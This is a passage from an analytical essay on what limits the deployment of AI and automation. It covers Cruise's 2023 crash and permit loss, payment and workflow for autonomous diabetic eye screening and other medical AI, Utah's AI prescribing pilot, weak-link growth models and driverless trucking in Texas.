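On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet because its software mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over. Cruise lost its California permits three weeks later, though there was no sign that riders had stopped using its service.

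Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to let a video show the dragging. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left it out. The DMV suspended the permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

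Public hostility was the weakest of the possible causes. San Francisco's officials had opposed Cruise for months, but in August the state's Public Utilities Commission still let it charge for rides across the city at all hours. The new factors in October were the crash and what Cruise told regulators about it.

Reliability clearly mattered, because without the software's mistake Cruise would have had nothing to hide. Its cars had also stalled in traffic and obstructed fire engines. But Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November to correct the software, and a year later it still had no driverless service. If that fault had been the whole problem, some cars should have been back in service by then.

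The same agency's treatment of Waymo suggests that candour made the difference in how severely it acted. After Waymo's freeway errors in 2026, the DMV called its freeway driving a hazard and banned it, but left its city service alone. Against Cruise, the DMV had also alleged misrepresentation, and it stopped all of the company's driverless driving. The comparison is rough, since Waymo had a far longer safety record by then and its cars had hurt nobody in the work zones. Still, when a regulator relies on a company's own account of a crash and that account proves false, it has to doubt all the company's other assurances.

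General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, citing the cost of expanding and a more competitive market. Waymo had tripled its weekly trips between May and October of that year, while Cruise was testing in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with people behind the wheel.

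## The view that payment and workflow bind: the case of healthcare

A robotaxi company collects fares from its riders. In American healthcare, the patient, the clinic that buys a tool and the insurer that pays the bill are usually separate, so a clinic may turn down an accurate, insured tool that patients like because the clinic would lose money on it. It may also turn the tool down because its staff don't have the time or room to run it, which is a problem of workflow (who does what, where and in what order).

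In *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022) argued that two things greatly influence whether a clinic adopts an AI tool: how much an insurer pays for a service, and how likely it is to pay at all for a particular patient. One of their examples is telemedicine, which spread during the pandemic when insurers started paying for it in more circumstances. But patients were also avoiding waiting rooms at the time, so payment doesn't explain all of the increase. Abràmoff created the tool that serves as the paper's main case, and he discloses this conflict of interest.

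### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina for years before the patient notices. Early treatment prevents most of the resulting blindness, so about 40 million Americans need an eye exam every year. Even in rich countries, more than half of patients miss the exam, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Usually a family doctor or diabetes clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist, which means a second appointment on another day, often in a different building.

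Abràmoff's tool, first called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore, removes that appointment for most patients. A clinic staff member photographs both retinas with a robotic camera, and the software reports during the visit whether the patient has the disease. No doctor looks at the pictures, and only patients with a positive result go on to a specialist. In the trial that supported its approval, the software caught 87 percent of the patients who had the disease and cleared 91 percent of those who didn't.

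The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the tool in April 2018, making it the first medical AI in the country to give a diagnosis without a doctor. But an American clinic also needs a billing code, a number that identifies the service to the insurer. The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes, created one for AI eye exams in 2019, and clinics could use it from 2021.

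Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports how often AI was used to detect the disease. Shah, Sokol and colleagues searched the records of nearly 5 million patients with diabetes at 62 American healthcare organisations.

| Date | What changed | AI eye exams billed per 100,000 patients with diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | The FDA authorises the tool | No code to count |
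| January 2021 | Clinics can bill with the new code | 58 in 2021 |
| January 2022 | Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, sets a national price | 58.6 in 2023 |

Use hardly changed after January 2022, although it should have risen if clinics had been waiting for Medicare's price. The data are less informative about the FDA's decision, because clinics that screened patients in 2019 had no code to bill with and so do not appear in them. Medicare's regional contractors had already set their own prices in 2021, so the 2022 price made payment more predictable rather than introducing it.

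Clinics in the same 62 organisations did want more eye photographs. Between 2021 and 2023, their use of the older codes for remote imaging, where a person elsewhere reads the picture, rose by 185 percent. Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, who all worked for the AI tool's maker, Digital Diagnostics, wrote in *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (2023) that remote reading had had limited success, but in these organisations it was growing much faster than their product.

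AI screening was also concentrated in the South, where more than 80 percent of the patients who had it lived, compared with about 40 percent of those who had other kinds of eye imaging. Medicare's price can't explain that pattern because it is nearly the same everywhere, but the pattern could come from a few health systems that had organised their clinics around the camera.

### What a clinic earns from an exam

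A more careful version of the payment argument is that insurers paid, but too little. Digital Diagnostics based its price on what Medicare already spent. Medicare's median payment for a specialist's eye exam was $175 in 2015, and the company assumed that 30 percent of Medicare patients with diabetes had one. With $v_c$ for the payment per exam and $c$ for the share of patients examined, the price at which Medicare could examine everyone for the same total is

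$$v_e = v_c \times c = 175 \times 0.3 = 52.5.$$

For every 100 patients, 30 exams at $175 cost the same as 100 exams at $52.50, a total of $5,250. The company settled on about $55. The formula gives the lowest price where the fewest patients get examined, which is where the exam is most needed. The price also depends heavily on the assumed exam rate of 30 percent. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites research that 50 to 60 percent of Medicare patients with diabetes had yearly exams, and at 55 percent the formula gives $96.

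Medicare's national rate for the AI exam in 2026 is $46.76, according to Optos' *2026 Retinal Imaging CPT Codes and Rates*. A clinic that paid the maker $55 per exam would lose $8.24 on every Medicare patient. Private insurers often pay more than Medicare. If they paid 50 percent more (an invented figure), the clinic would receive $70.14 and gain $15.14 per privately insured patient, so it would break even if about 35 percent of the patients it screened had private insurance. The maker can charge by volume, so some clinics may pay less than $55. Because the AI exam counts towards the quality scores of clinics and health plans, a clinic whose income depends partly on its score may accept a small loss.

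Medicare pays even less for remote reading, $30.39 when a doctor interprets the picture and $18.70 when other staff review it, yet remote reading grew and the AI exam didn't. This suggests that low payment isn't the whole explanation, though remote reading may also cost a clinic less, especially if its own eye department does the work. Comparing clinics would give better evidence, because private insurers pay very different prices for the same AI services and American law makes them publish their rates. If low payment limits use of the AI exam, clinics with higher rates should screen a larger share of their patients.

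### Removing the second appointment

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, directly tested a change in workflow. They randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre either to have an AI eye exam during their visit or to receive a referral to an eye specialist and a scripted explanation of why the exam matters.

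| | AI exam during the visit | Referral to a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 81 | 82 |
| Had an eye exam within six months | 81 (100%) | 18 (22%) |
| Had a positive AI result | 25 | – |
| Saw a specialist after a positive result | 16 of 25 (64%) | – |

A 100 percent completion rate was almost certain once patients had agreed to an exam on the spot. The 22 percent figure is more informative because it shows how many patients a clinic loses by asking them to come back another day, even after a careful explanation.

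The software also raised false alarms. Accuracy figures from a retina specialist's review of the pictures imply that about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease. None of the 18 people examined in the referral group had it. If chance split the cases evenly between the groups, about ten people in the referral group also had the disease, and six months of referrals found none of them.

The trial shows more clearly that the second appointment matters than that AI does. A camera in the clinic and a specialist reading the pictures the next day would also have saved patients the trip. Wolf and colleagues left that comparison to later studies. They think the immediate result helped, because a patient who has just heard bad news is more likely to act on it. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* summarises an American study of adults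 that also suggests this. In that study, 35.5 percent of patients screened with AI help went to a follow-up appointment within three months, compared with 12 percent of the others.

Ordinary clinics get much smaller gains. Johns Hopkins Medicine started using the AI exam in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. By 2021, the share of patients who had their yearly exam had risen by 7.6 percentage points more in those clinics than in Hopkins clinics without the tool, compared with a gain of 78 points in the trial. Many Hopkins patients were already having exams, which left less room for improvement. Staff in a busy clinic also have to remember to offer the exam and find ten minutes for it, and some adults' pictures are unusable.

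These cases come close to testing payment and workflow separately. The 62 organisations got a predictable payment, and their use of the tool stayed flat. Hopkins changed its workflow before there was a billing code, and more patients had exams. So workflow was probably the binding constraint for most clinics, with payment the next limit. But Hopkins is a rich academic system whose own researchers study the tool, and it could absorb a loss of $8 a patient. A small practice might reorganise its day and then find that the exam doesn't cover its costs.

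The apparently low use of installed cameras also suggests that the difficulty lies inside the clinic. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's statement that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. If the 2023 rate held for all 40 million Americans with diabetes, clinics would bill about 23,000 AI exams a year, or about 23 for each clinic with the system. The estimate is rough, since the 62 organisations may not be typical and some clinics may screen without billing. Even if it is five times too low, these clinics would average only two or three AI exams a week.

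England has had a national programme for diabetic eye screening since 2003, while the United States has none, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. The same review describes clinics in Thailand where the software rejected many pictures and disrupted the staff's routine, so adding AI to an organised screening system doesn't guarantee a smooth start. Canada could help show how much payment matters, because it has no billing rate for the AI exam. Researchers who estimated the exam's cost there had to use the US Medicare fee, AJMC (2026) reports. If the exam spreads in Canada without a billing rate, a billing code is not essential.

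### Counting claims for all medical AI

Other medical AI tools had also passed FDA review without reaching many patients. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion claims for codes that exist only for AI services. The FDA had approved more than 500 AI devices by then, but only two uses had passed 10,000 claims: the eye exam and a test for coronary artery disease that estimates blood flow to the heart from a CT scan.

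| Patients covered | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance, 16 million eligible adults | 335 services in 2018 | 6,939 in 2023 |
| Medicare | 4,135 claims in 2018 | 157,956 in 2023 |
| Sample of national claims | 6,300 patients in January 2024 | Almost 17,000 in December 2025 |

The first row comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*; the second from Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*; and the third, the newest count, from Pajerowski (2026), *AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The growth in all three partly reflects new billing codes, since a service that clinics already used appears in the claims only once it has a code. The totals are still small, with private insurers paying for fewer than one AI service per 2,000 eligible adults in 2023.

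The coronary test, which made up three-quarters of the privately insured services, is also among the best paid. Pajerowski found median rates from tens of dollars to just over $1,000 across 21 groups of AI services, with heart tests near the top and the eye exam far below them. This supports the payment view, though the coronary test also had more time to spread, because its codes date from 2018.

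A fixed national price seems to matter less than a high one. Of the AI codes that Manatt listed, only the eye exam's had a national Medicare price in 2023. Regional contractors still set the prices for the coronary test and for software that looks for a weak heart in an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The electrocardiogram code was new in 2023, and clinicians used it for almost 40,000 Medicare patients, more than a third of all who received AI care that year. Manatt thinks a Mayo Clinic trial probably explains the surge. If so, the largest jump in the data came from one institution that had built the tool into its patients' care.

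Contracts to pay for AI services are now far more common than use of those services. In four large private insurance networks, more than 200,000 provider organisations had an agreed rate for at least one AI service, but only about 1,000 providers a month billed for one in Pajerowski's sample. The true ratio is less extreme than 200 to 1, because the sample misses many claims and insurers can add a code to a long price list without the clinic ever planning to use it. Still, the lack of a contract seems unlikely to be what holds most clinics back.

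Growth since 2024 has also come mainly from providers using AI for more patients. The number of billing providers rose by about 40 percent between January 2024 and its peak in October 2025, while the number of patients had nearly tripled by December. This pattern would arise if clinics had to work out staffing, training and billing only once and could then add patients cheaply. Billing can itself be a nuisance. In May 2026, the American Medical Association was still answering questions in CPT Assistant's *Coding Clarification* (2026) about how to report the eye codes.

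### Radiology

Radiology has many more cleared tools. By April 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most have no billing code of their own. The software marks a possible bleed or nodule, the radiologist still reads the scan, and the insurer pays the same fee as before. Insurance claims therefore can't show how many hospitals use these tools, but surveys of radiologists give a rough idea. About 30 percent of those who answered the American College of Radiology's 2020 survey used AI, as did 48 percent in a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology.

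Medicare has paid hospitals extra for a few tools, including software that detects strokes. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, the extra payment covered at most 65 percent of the tool's cost, applied only when a patient's stay cost the hospital more than Medicare's fixed payment, and ended after three years.

Without extra payment for using a tool, a hospital has to recover the cost through saved time. Suppose a hospital pays $150,000 a year for software that it uses on 50,000 scans, and a radiologist's hour is worth $300 (all invented figures). The software costs $3 per scan, so it must save 36 seconds of the radiologist's time on each scan to break even. A radiologist can easily lose that much time opening another window and dismissing false alarms, which is why two hospitals with the same software can reach opposite conclusions about its value. The saved time also brings in money only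 if more scans are waiting to be read.

Radiologists already read images on a screen, so an AI tool fits into their existing work. To offer an AI eye exam, a family doctor's clinic has to add a camera, a trained operator and another step to the visit. That difference may explain why radiologists adopted AI without being able to bill for it, while most clinics ignored an eye exam they could bill for. The comparison is loose, because a radiologist who uses one tool once a week counts as a user in a survey.

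American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025, nine years after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon outperform them. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading scans, and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and performing procedures. Software that cut reading time by a fifth would save about 7 percent of the working day, but if the number of scans grew by 3 percent a year, that saving would be gone in a little over two years. Most cleared tools also look for a single problem, so someone still has to check the rest of the scan. Software that could read a whole scan and sign the report would save more time, but then liability and the law on who may sign would become much more important limits.

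### Utah's prescriptions

Utah has begun to loosen that kind of law for medicines. Normally only a licensed clinician may prescribe a drug, so a company whose software could prescribe alone still has to pay a doctor to sign. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for companies that accept certain conditions. The state first let one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. In October 2026 it also let an AI from the start-up Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

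A new prescription requires the AI to judge what is wrong, unlike a renewal, which continues a treatment a doctor once chose. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments, and Utah relaxes supervision as the number of patients grows. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

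The evidence behind each step is modest. If a doctor approves 100 prescriptions unchanged, we can be 95 percent confident only that the AI errs less than once in 33 cases, by the same reasoning as for clean miles in driverless cars. With 500 prescriptions, the limit is once in 167. That may be enough for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but it would be weak evidence for drugs that can.

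The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) permits only the service Nolla proposed, for twelve months from launch. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm or sell patients' data. Federal law still applies in full.

The pilot is a good test of the licence because it largely removes the two obstacles that slowed the eye exam. Patients pay Nolla directly, from $4.99 a month, so it needs no billing code, and they use it without visiting a clinic, so staff don't have to reorganise their day. If the need for a doctor's signature held this service back, patients should queue for approval during the first stage. The number of new patients a week should then jump after the 100th patient, and perhaps again after the 500th, even if the price and advertising stay the same. If few people want an AI to treat their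 acne, new patients will arrive at the same pace in all three stages.

A doctor's signature may cost too little to limit deployment. If a doctor spends two minutes on each new patient at $4 a minute (again invented), approval costs $8, which is more than Nolla's first monthly fee but only 13 percent of a year's fees. Approval would then be a serious cost only if most patients left after a month or two. Some of Nolla's patients may switch from online services where doctors already sign acne prescriptions, so the total number of acne prescriptions in Utah, compared with neighbouring states that kept the rule, is a better measure of the rule's effect than Nolla's own growth.

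A jump after the 500th patient would be fairly strong evidence that the licence had been limiting growth. Flat growth would be harder to interpret, because a company that may lose its permission after twelve months has little reason to spend heavily on finding patients, even if the permission is useful to it.

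## The view that no single constraint binds

In several of the cases so far, removing one obstacle achieved little, as when Texas opened its roads to driverless cars and when Medicare set a national price for the AI eye exam. That need not mean some other single obstacle was to blame. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give a reason to expect small gains whichever obstacle is removed first. They treat production as a large set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, so output depends most on the weak links, the tasks that are still slow.

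### What one perfect task is worth

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 and a task becomes 10 percent more expensive than the rest, firms cut their relative use of it by about 3 percent. With $Y_i$ for the output of task $i$ and $\alpha_i$ for its importance, total output is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i Y_i^{-\rho}\right)^{-1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}.$$

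Jones and Tonetti set $\sigma$ below 1, which makes $\rho$ positive. A task with a tiny output then dominates the sum, even when other tasks have huge outputs.

Now let one task become infinitely productive, so that its term drops out of the sum. In a competitive market, the term's share of the sum equals the task's share of total cost, $c$, which leaves $1-c$ of the sum. Output therefore rises by the factor

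$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$ the exponent is 1, and perfecting a task that accounts for a tenth of costs raises output by 11 percent. Doubling the task's productivity already raises output by 5 percent, and a tenfold improvement raises it by 10 percent.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of cost | Gain at $\sigma = 0.3$ | Gain at $\sigma = 0.5$ | Gain at $\sigma = 0.75$ |
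|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| A task with a tenth of the costs | 10% | 5% | 11% | 37% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The first and last rows are Jones and Tonetti's examples for the American economy, and they use 0.3 as their main value. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones's journal article assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and finds a gain of only 19 percent. The formula gives this result when the elasticity is 0.2.

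Fixing several tasks together raises output by more than the sum of the gains from fixing each one alone. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and five tasks each account for a tenth of a firm's costs, perfecting one of them would raise output by 11 percent, while perfecting all five would double it.

### The robotaxi chain with some give in it

The strict chain of four limits is the extreme case of this model. As $\sigma$ falls towards zero, $\rho$ grows without bound and the smallest capacity dominates the sum. With a larger $\sigma$, the inputs can partly replace one another.

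The table puts the robotaxi operator's capacities (400 deliveries, 250 fit-out slots, 300 depot spaces and 1,000 licences a month) into the formula with equal weights.

| | Strict chain | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles added a month | 250 | 286 | 335 | 369 |
| Shadow price of fit-out | 1 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Shadow price of depots | 0 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
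| Shadow price of deliveries | 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Shadow price of licences | 0 | almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Vehicles added with unlimited fit-out | 300 | 347 | 448 | 585 |

Outside the strict chain, every limit has a positive shadow price, so all four bind by the definition used so far. None is the single bottleneck, though fit-out matters most. Observers who blamed depots and observers who blamed vehicles could both be right about the same city in the same month.

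### Quality and institutions

The idea of weak links predates the current wave of AI. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) takes its name from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, even though thousands of its other parts worked. In Kremer's model, each of $n$ workers does one task, and $q_i$ is the share of the product's value that survives task $i$. Leaving out capital, expected output is proportional to the product $q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$. Ten tasks at 95 percent leave 60 percent of the value. Raising one of them to 99 percent increases that to 62 percent, while raising all ten increases it to 90 percent. Adding more workers to a task doesn't make up for low skill, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

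In this model, improving one step raises the value of improving the others. In Wolf and colleagues' eye-screening trial, 36 percent of the patients with a positive result did not see a specialist. If they all went, then for every 100 patients who would test positive if screened, a clinic that screened everyone would send 36 more to a specialist, while a clinic that screened only 22 percent would send 8 more. Gans and Goldfarb apply Kremer's model to automation in *O-Ring Automation* and find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together for any of the automation to be profitable.

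Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, argue that the slow steps lie outside the technology. A later guide in their newsletter of the same name divides progress into four stages: better models, products built on them, users who learn to work with the products, and changes to organisations and laws. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes only those on the first. Their example of a slow institution is American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious.

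Some of the constraints Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as unreformed laws, have no wage bill, so they can't be measured the way Jones and Tonetti's weak links can. Those weak links are tasks that people still do, and the wages for them show up in national accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. Only evidence on how fast organisations take up AI can count for or against it.

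### Growth projections

Jones and Tonetti project growth with a model in which automation leads to further automation. More output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They ran the model twice, once with machines improving as they have across American private business since 1950 and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry. They labelled the March 2026 draft preliminary.

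| | Past pattern continues | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

The figures were still changing. The January draft, also by Jones and Tonetti, put the machines' lead at 5 points or more, and the March draft lowered it to at least 3. In May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) presented newer runs in which growth in the fast case reached 13 percent.

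The weakest input is the share of tasks automated by each date. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in each period, and call this a "heroic measurement". On this evidence, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half that, the machines' estimated lead would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

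A low elasticity of substitution between tasks has better support. Computers' share of private business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing power in use grew enormously. This is what should happen when a task gets cheaper and nothing else can replace the slow tasks. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because capital also replaces labour by taking over new tasks.

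Jones uses self-driving cars to show how slowly this can go. Driverless cars finished a desert race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 2005, more than twenty years ago.

### Replies to the weak-link argument

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas over all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies aim research at whatever is holding them up. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports this objection with a formal model in which, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, firms put extra capital into the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. But spending on a bottleneck doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Waymo's cars drove into a freeway closure months after the company had rewritten its software to prevent that.

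Coey also proposes treating AI agents as digital workers, whose number grows with investment rather than the birth rate, and doubts that estimates from the past forty years will hold once AI changes how research works. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Some economists have built related models, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews one in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

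Firms can also redesign the chain. The formula for a perfected task holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which leaves the people and machines it frees idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and worked equally well there, the exponent would be $1/(1-\sigma)$, and perfecting all cognitive work at $\sigma = 0.3$ would raise output by 78 percent instead of 19 percent. The higher figure overstates the gain in transport, because a freed safety driver can't replace a missing grid connection. But the true gain must exceed the fixed-task figure wherever some of the freed workers are useful elsewhere.

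Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the gain from AI depends on how the work is arranged. Suppose a job has eight steps of ten minutes, AI can do four of them, and a person spends five minutes checking each unbroken run of AI steps. The firm saves 35 minutes if the four steps are adjacent but only 20 if they are all separate. Giving AI one more step saves 15 minutes if that step joins two runs and 5 if it stands alone. Small improvements in AI can therefore save little time for a while and then a lot at once. They also find that AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones.

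The blog Bayesian Investor disagrees most sharply about speed. It expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, reads Jones's slower case as putting that in the 2040s or later, and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. But if energy became the next weak link, as the blog expects, $\sigma$ would still determine how much a shortage of energy held back everything else. The weak link could grow faster, though, since a country can build power stations faster than it can raise workers. The forecast for robots also extends a trend in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete to physical work, and warehouse picking gives reason for caution about that step.

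### Which numbers would settle it

Much of this dispute turns on two numbers, the elasticity and the yearly rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti summarise how strongly growth feeds on itself in a single quantity, $\Phi$. Below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates without limit. With $x$ for the automation rate and $g$ for current growth, and with workers improving at 0.5 percent a year,

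$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + x/(1-\sigma)}{g}.$$

At $\sigma = 0.3$, $x = 1.7$ percent and $g = 3$ percent, $\Phi$ is just under 1. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.5 with the other inputs unchanged increases $\Phi$ to 1.3. The slow case is therefore slow partly because its inputs are close to the dividing line, which is due in part to ChatGPT's estimate of $x$.

The forecasts for robots will be testable soon. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, they would do about 83 percent of tasks in private business by 2030, up from 81 percent in 2023. If Bayesian Investor is right, machines should by then be capable of almost all the tasks that growth depends on, and the share of tasks they do should have begun to rise sharply.

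The elasticity is harder to measure for a single industry. An observer can track a task's share of costs as the task gets cheaper. If sensors make up 20 percent of a robotaxi operator's costs and their price halves, the share should fall to 11 percent in a strict chain, 13 percent at $\sigma = 0.3$ and 15 percent at $\sigma = 0.5$. Wages and rents change at the same time, so differences that small would be hard to detect.

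No data can yet show whether some tasks will always need people. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or never do.

### Ranking limits by their effect

If several limits slow deployment at once, it helps to know how much easing each one would raise output. For small productivity gains from automation, *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows that a 1 percent rise in a sector's productivity raises total output by a percentage equal to the sector's Domar weight, which is its sales as a share of total output. A 1 percent productivity gain in a task that makes up a tenth of costs therefore raises output by a tenth of a percent, whatever the elasticity of substitution.

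The effects of larger changes have to be calculated with the full formula, and the ranking of the limits then depends on how much each one can change. Suppose the robotaxi operator can expand its fit-out capacity by 10 percent, expand its depot space by 50 percent, or persuade the city to double the operator's licences.

| Change | Extra vehicles a month, strict chain | Extra vehicles a month, $\sigma = 0.3$ |
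|---|---|---|
| 10% more fit-out capacity | 25 | 15 |
| 50% more depot space | 0 | 33 |
| Twice as many licences | 0 | 2 |

Fit-out has the highest shadow price in both columns, but at $\sigma = 0.3$ the depots are the better project because the operator can expand them much further. Someone looking for a single binding constraint would have rejected the depots. The table leaves out the costs of the three changes, which could reverse the order again, as could the side effects on other distortions that Hausmann and colleagues describe.

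Cost shares are a poor measure of limits that have no market price. A permit costs little, so its share of a company's spending is close to zero even in a city where the company cannot operate without one. Ranking limits by their share of spending would always put rules and public trust at the bottom. The cost of delay is a better guide to these limits.

The elasticity also depends on the place and the length of time. California law allowed no paid driverless rides in San Diego before August 2026, and extra vans could not replace the permit, so the strict chain described that city well. Over several years, Waymo could send the same vans to Tampa, and riders could take an Uber. In Jones's earlier *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, inputs can't easily replace one another but finished goods can. A single limit may explain nearly all of the number of driverless rides in one city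 next month. The model gives good reason to expect that removing any one limit will bring only a modest gain to a country's transport over a decade.

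## Where the views part: driverless trucks in Texas

Aurora Innovation makes a self-driving system for heavy trucks and uses it to haul freight between Texas cities. Kodiak AI runs driverless trucks in the Texas oilfields and is preparing to run them on highways. Each view of what limits deployment fits part of the two companies' history.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Texas allows vehicles with no one at the wheel |
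| Late 2022 | Aurora plans to start driverless haulage by the end of 2024 |
| 1 May 2025 | Aurora launches driverless freight between Dallas and Houston |
| May 2025 | Aurora puts a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck maker PACCAR |
| October 2025 | Aurora announces another fleet, to run without that person by mid-2026 |
| 28 April 2026 | California lifts its ban on testing driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds |
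| July 2026 | Aurora's second-generation trucks start on the Dallas to Houston route with nobody at the wheel |
| Early 2027 (planned) | Volvo removes the safety drivers from its Aurora-equipped trucks |

Texas also passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. Aurora's trucks were running empty in July 2026, so the company had whatever permission it needed by then.

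### Eight years with the road open

Texas law already allowed driverless trucking when Aurora (2022) set its target of launching a service by the end of 2024. The launch came four months late, and no change in state law explains the delay or the start. From 2017 to 2025, a company could get permission to run a driverless truck in Texas at almost no cost, but none was running a regular driverless highway service there.

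One legal obstacle remained. Paxton (2026) notes in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that the law requires a stopped truck's driver to put out warning devices on the road, which a truck with no one on board can't do. Paxton calls this a major issue for Aurora. Aurora launched anyway, so the rule did not prevent the service, though it may have made each driverless truck more expensive to support.

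Paxton also explains why highways turned out to be harder than they look. A highway is simpler than a city street most of the time, but a mistake there is more likely to be a catastrophe, and a truck needs much more room to stop. With speed $v$ and steady braking $a$, the braking distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 65 miles an hour (29 metres a second), a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in 60 metres. A loaded truck braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 140 metres, or 280 if a wet road halves its braking (these braking rates are rough illustrations). The truck's sensors therefore have to recognise a stalled car from much farther away than a car's sensors do. Aurora's newest long-range sensor can see a kilometre ahead, which gives the truck about 34 seconds at highway speed, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

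A lack of money is the other possible explanation for those years. Paxton lists the companies that dropped out. Locomation and Starsky Robotics shut down, Embark's value collapsed after it went public and another company bought it, and TuSimple left the United States. Starsky might have lasted longer with more money. But Waymo and Uber also gave up on trucks, and neither was short of money. Aurora lost $816 million in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026), and still held almost $1.5 billion in cash and investments at the end of that year. More money would have kept more companies working on driverless trucks, but it is much less clear that it would have put a truck with no one on board on the road sooner.

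Kodiak offers a better comparison because it works in both settings. By the end of June, it had 35 trucks hauling commercially with no humans in the cab in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico (Kodiak AI, 2026). It still had no driverless service on the highway. The two businesses share owners, lawyers and a single AI architecture, but each needs its own safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system can drive safely in one defined environment.

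Aurora's service on public highways rules out regulation as the limit on driverless trucks in Texas. Without that evidence, this pattern would also fit the view that regulation is the limit, because road law matters least in work like oilfield hauling.

Kodiak publishes the share of the claims and evidence in its highway safety case that is "materially complete".

| Date in 2026 | Share complete |
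|---|---|
| February | 84% |
| April | 86% |
| July | 91% |
| August | 93% |
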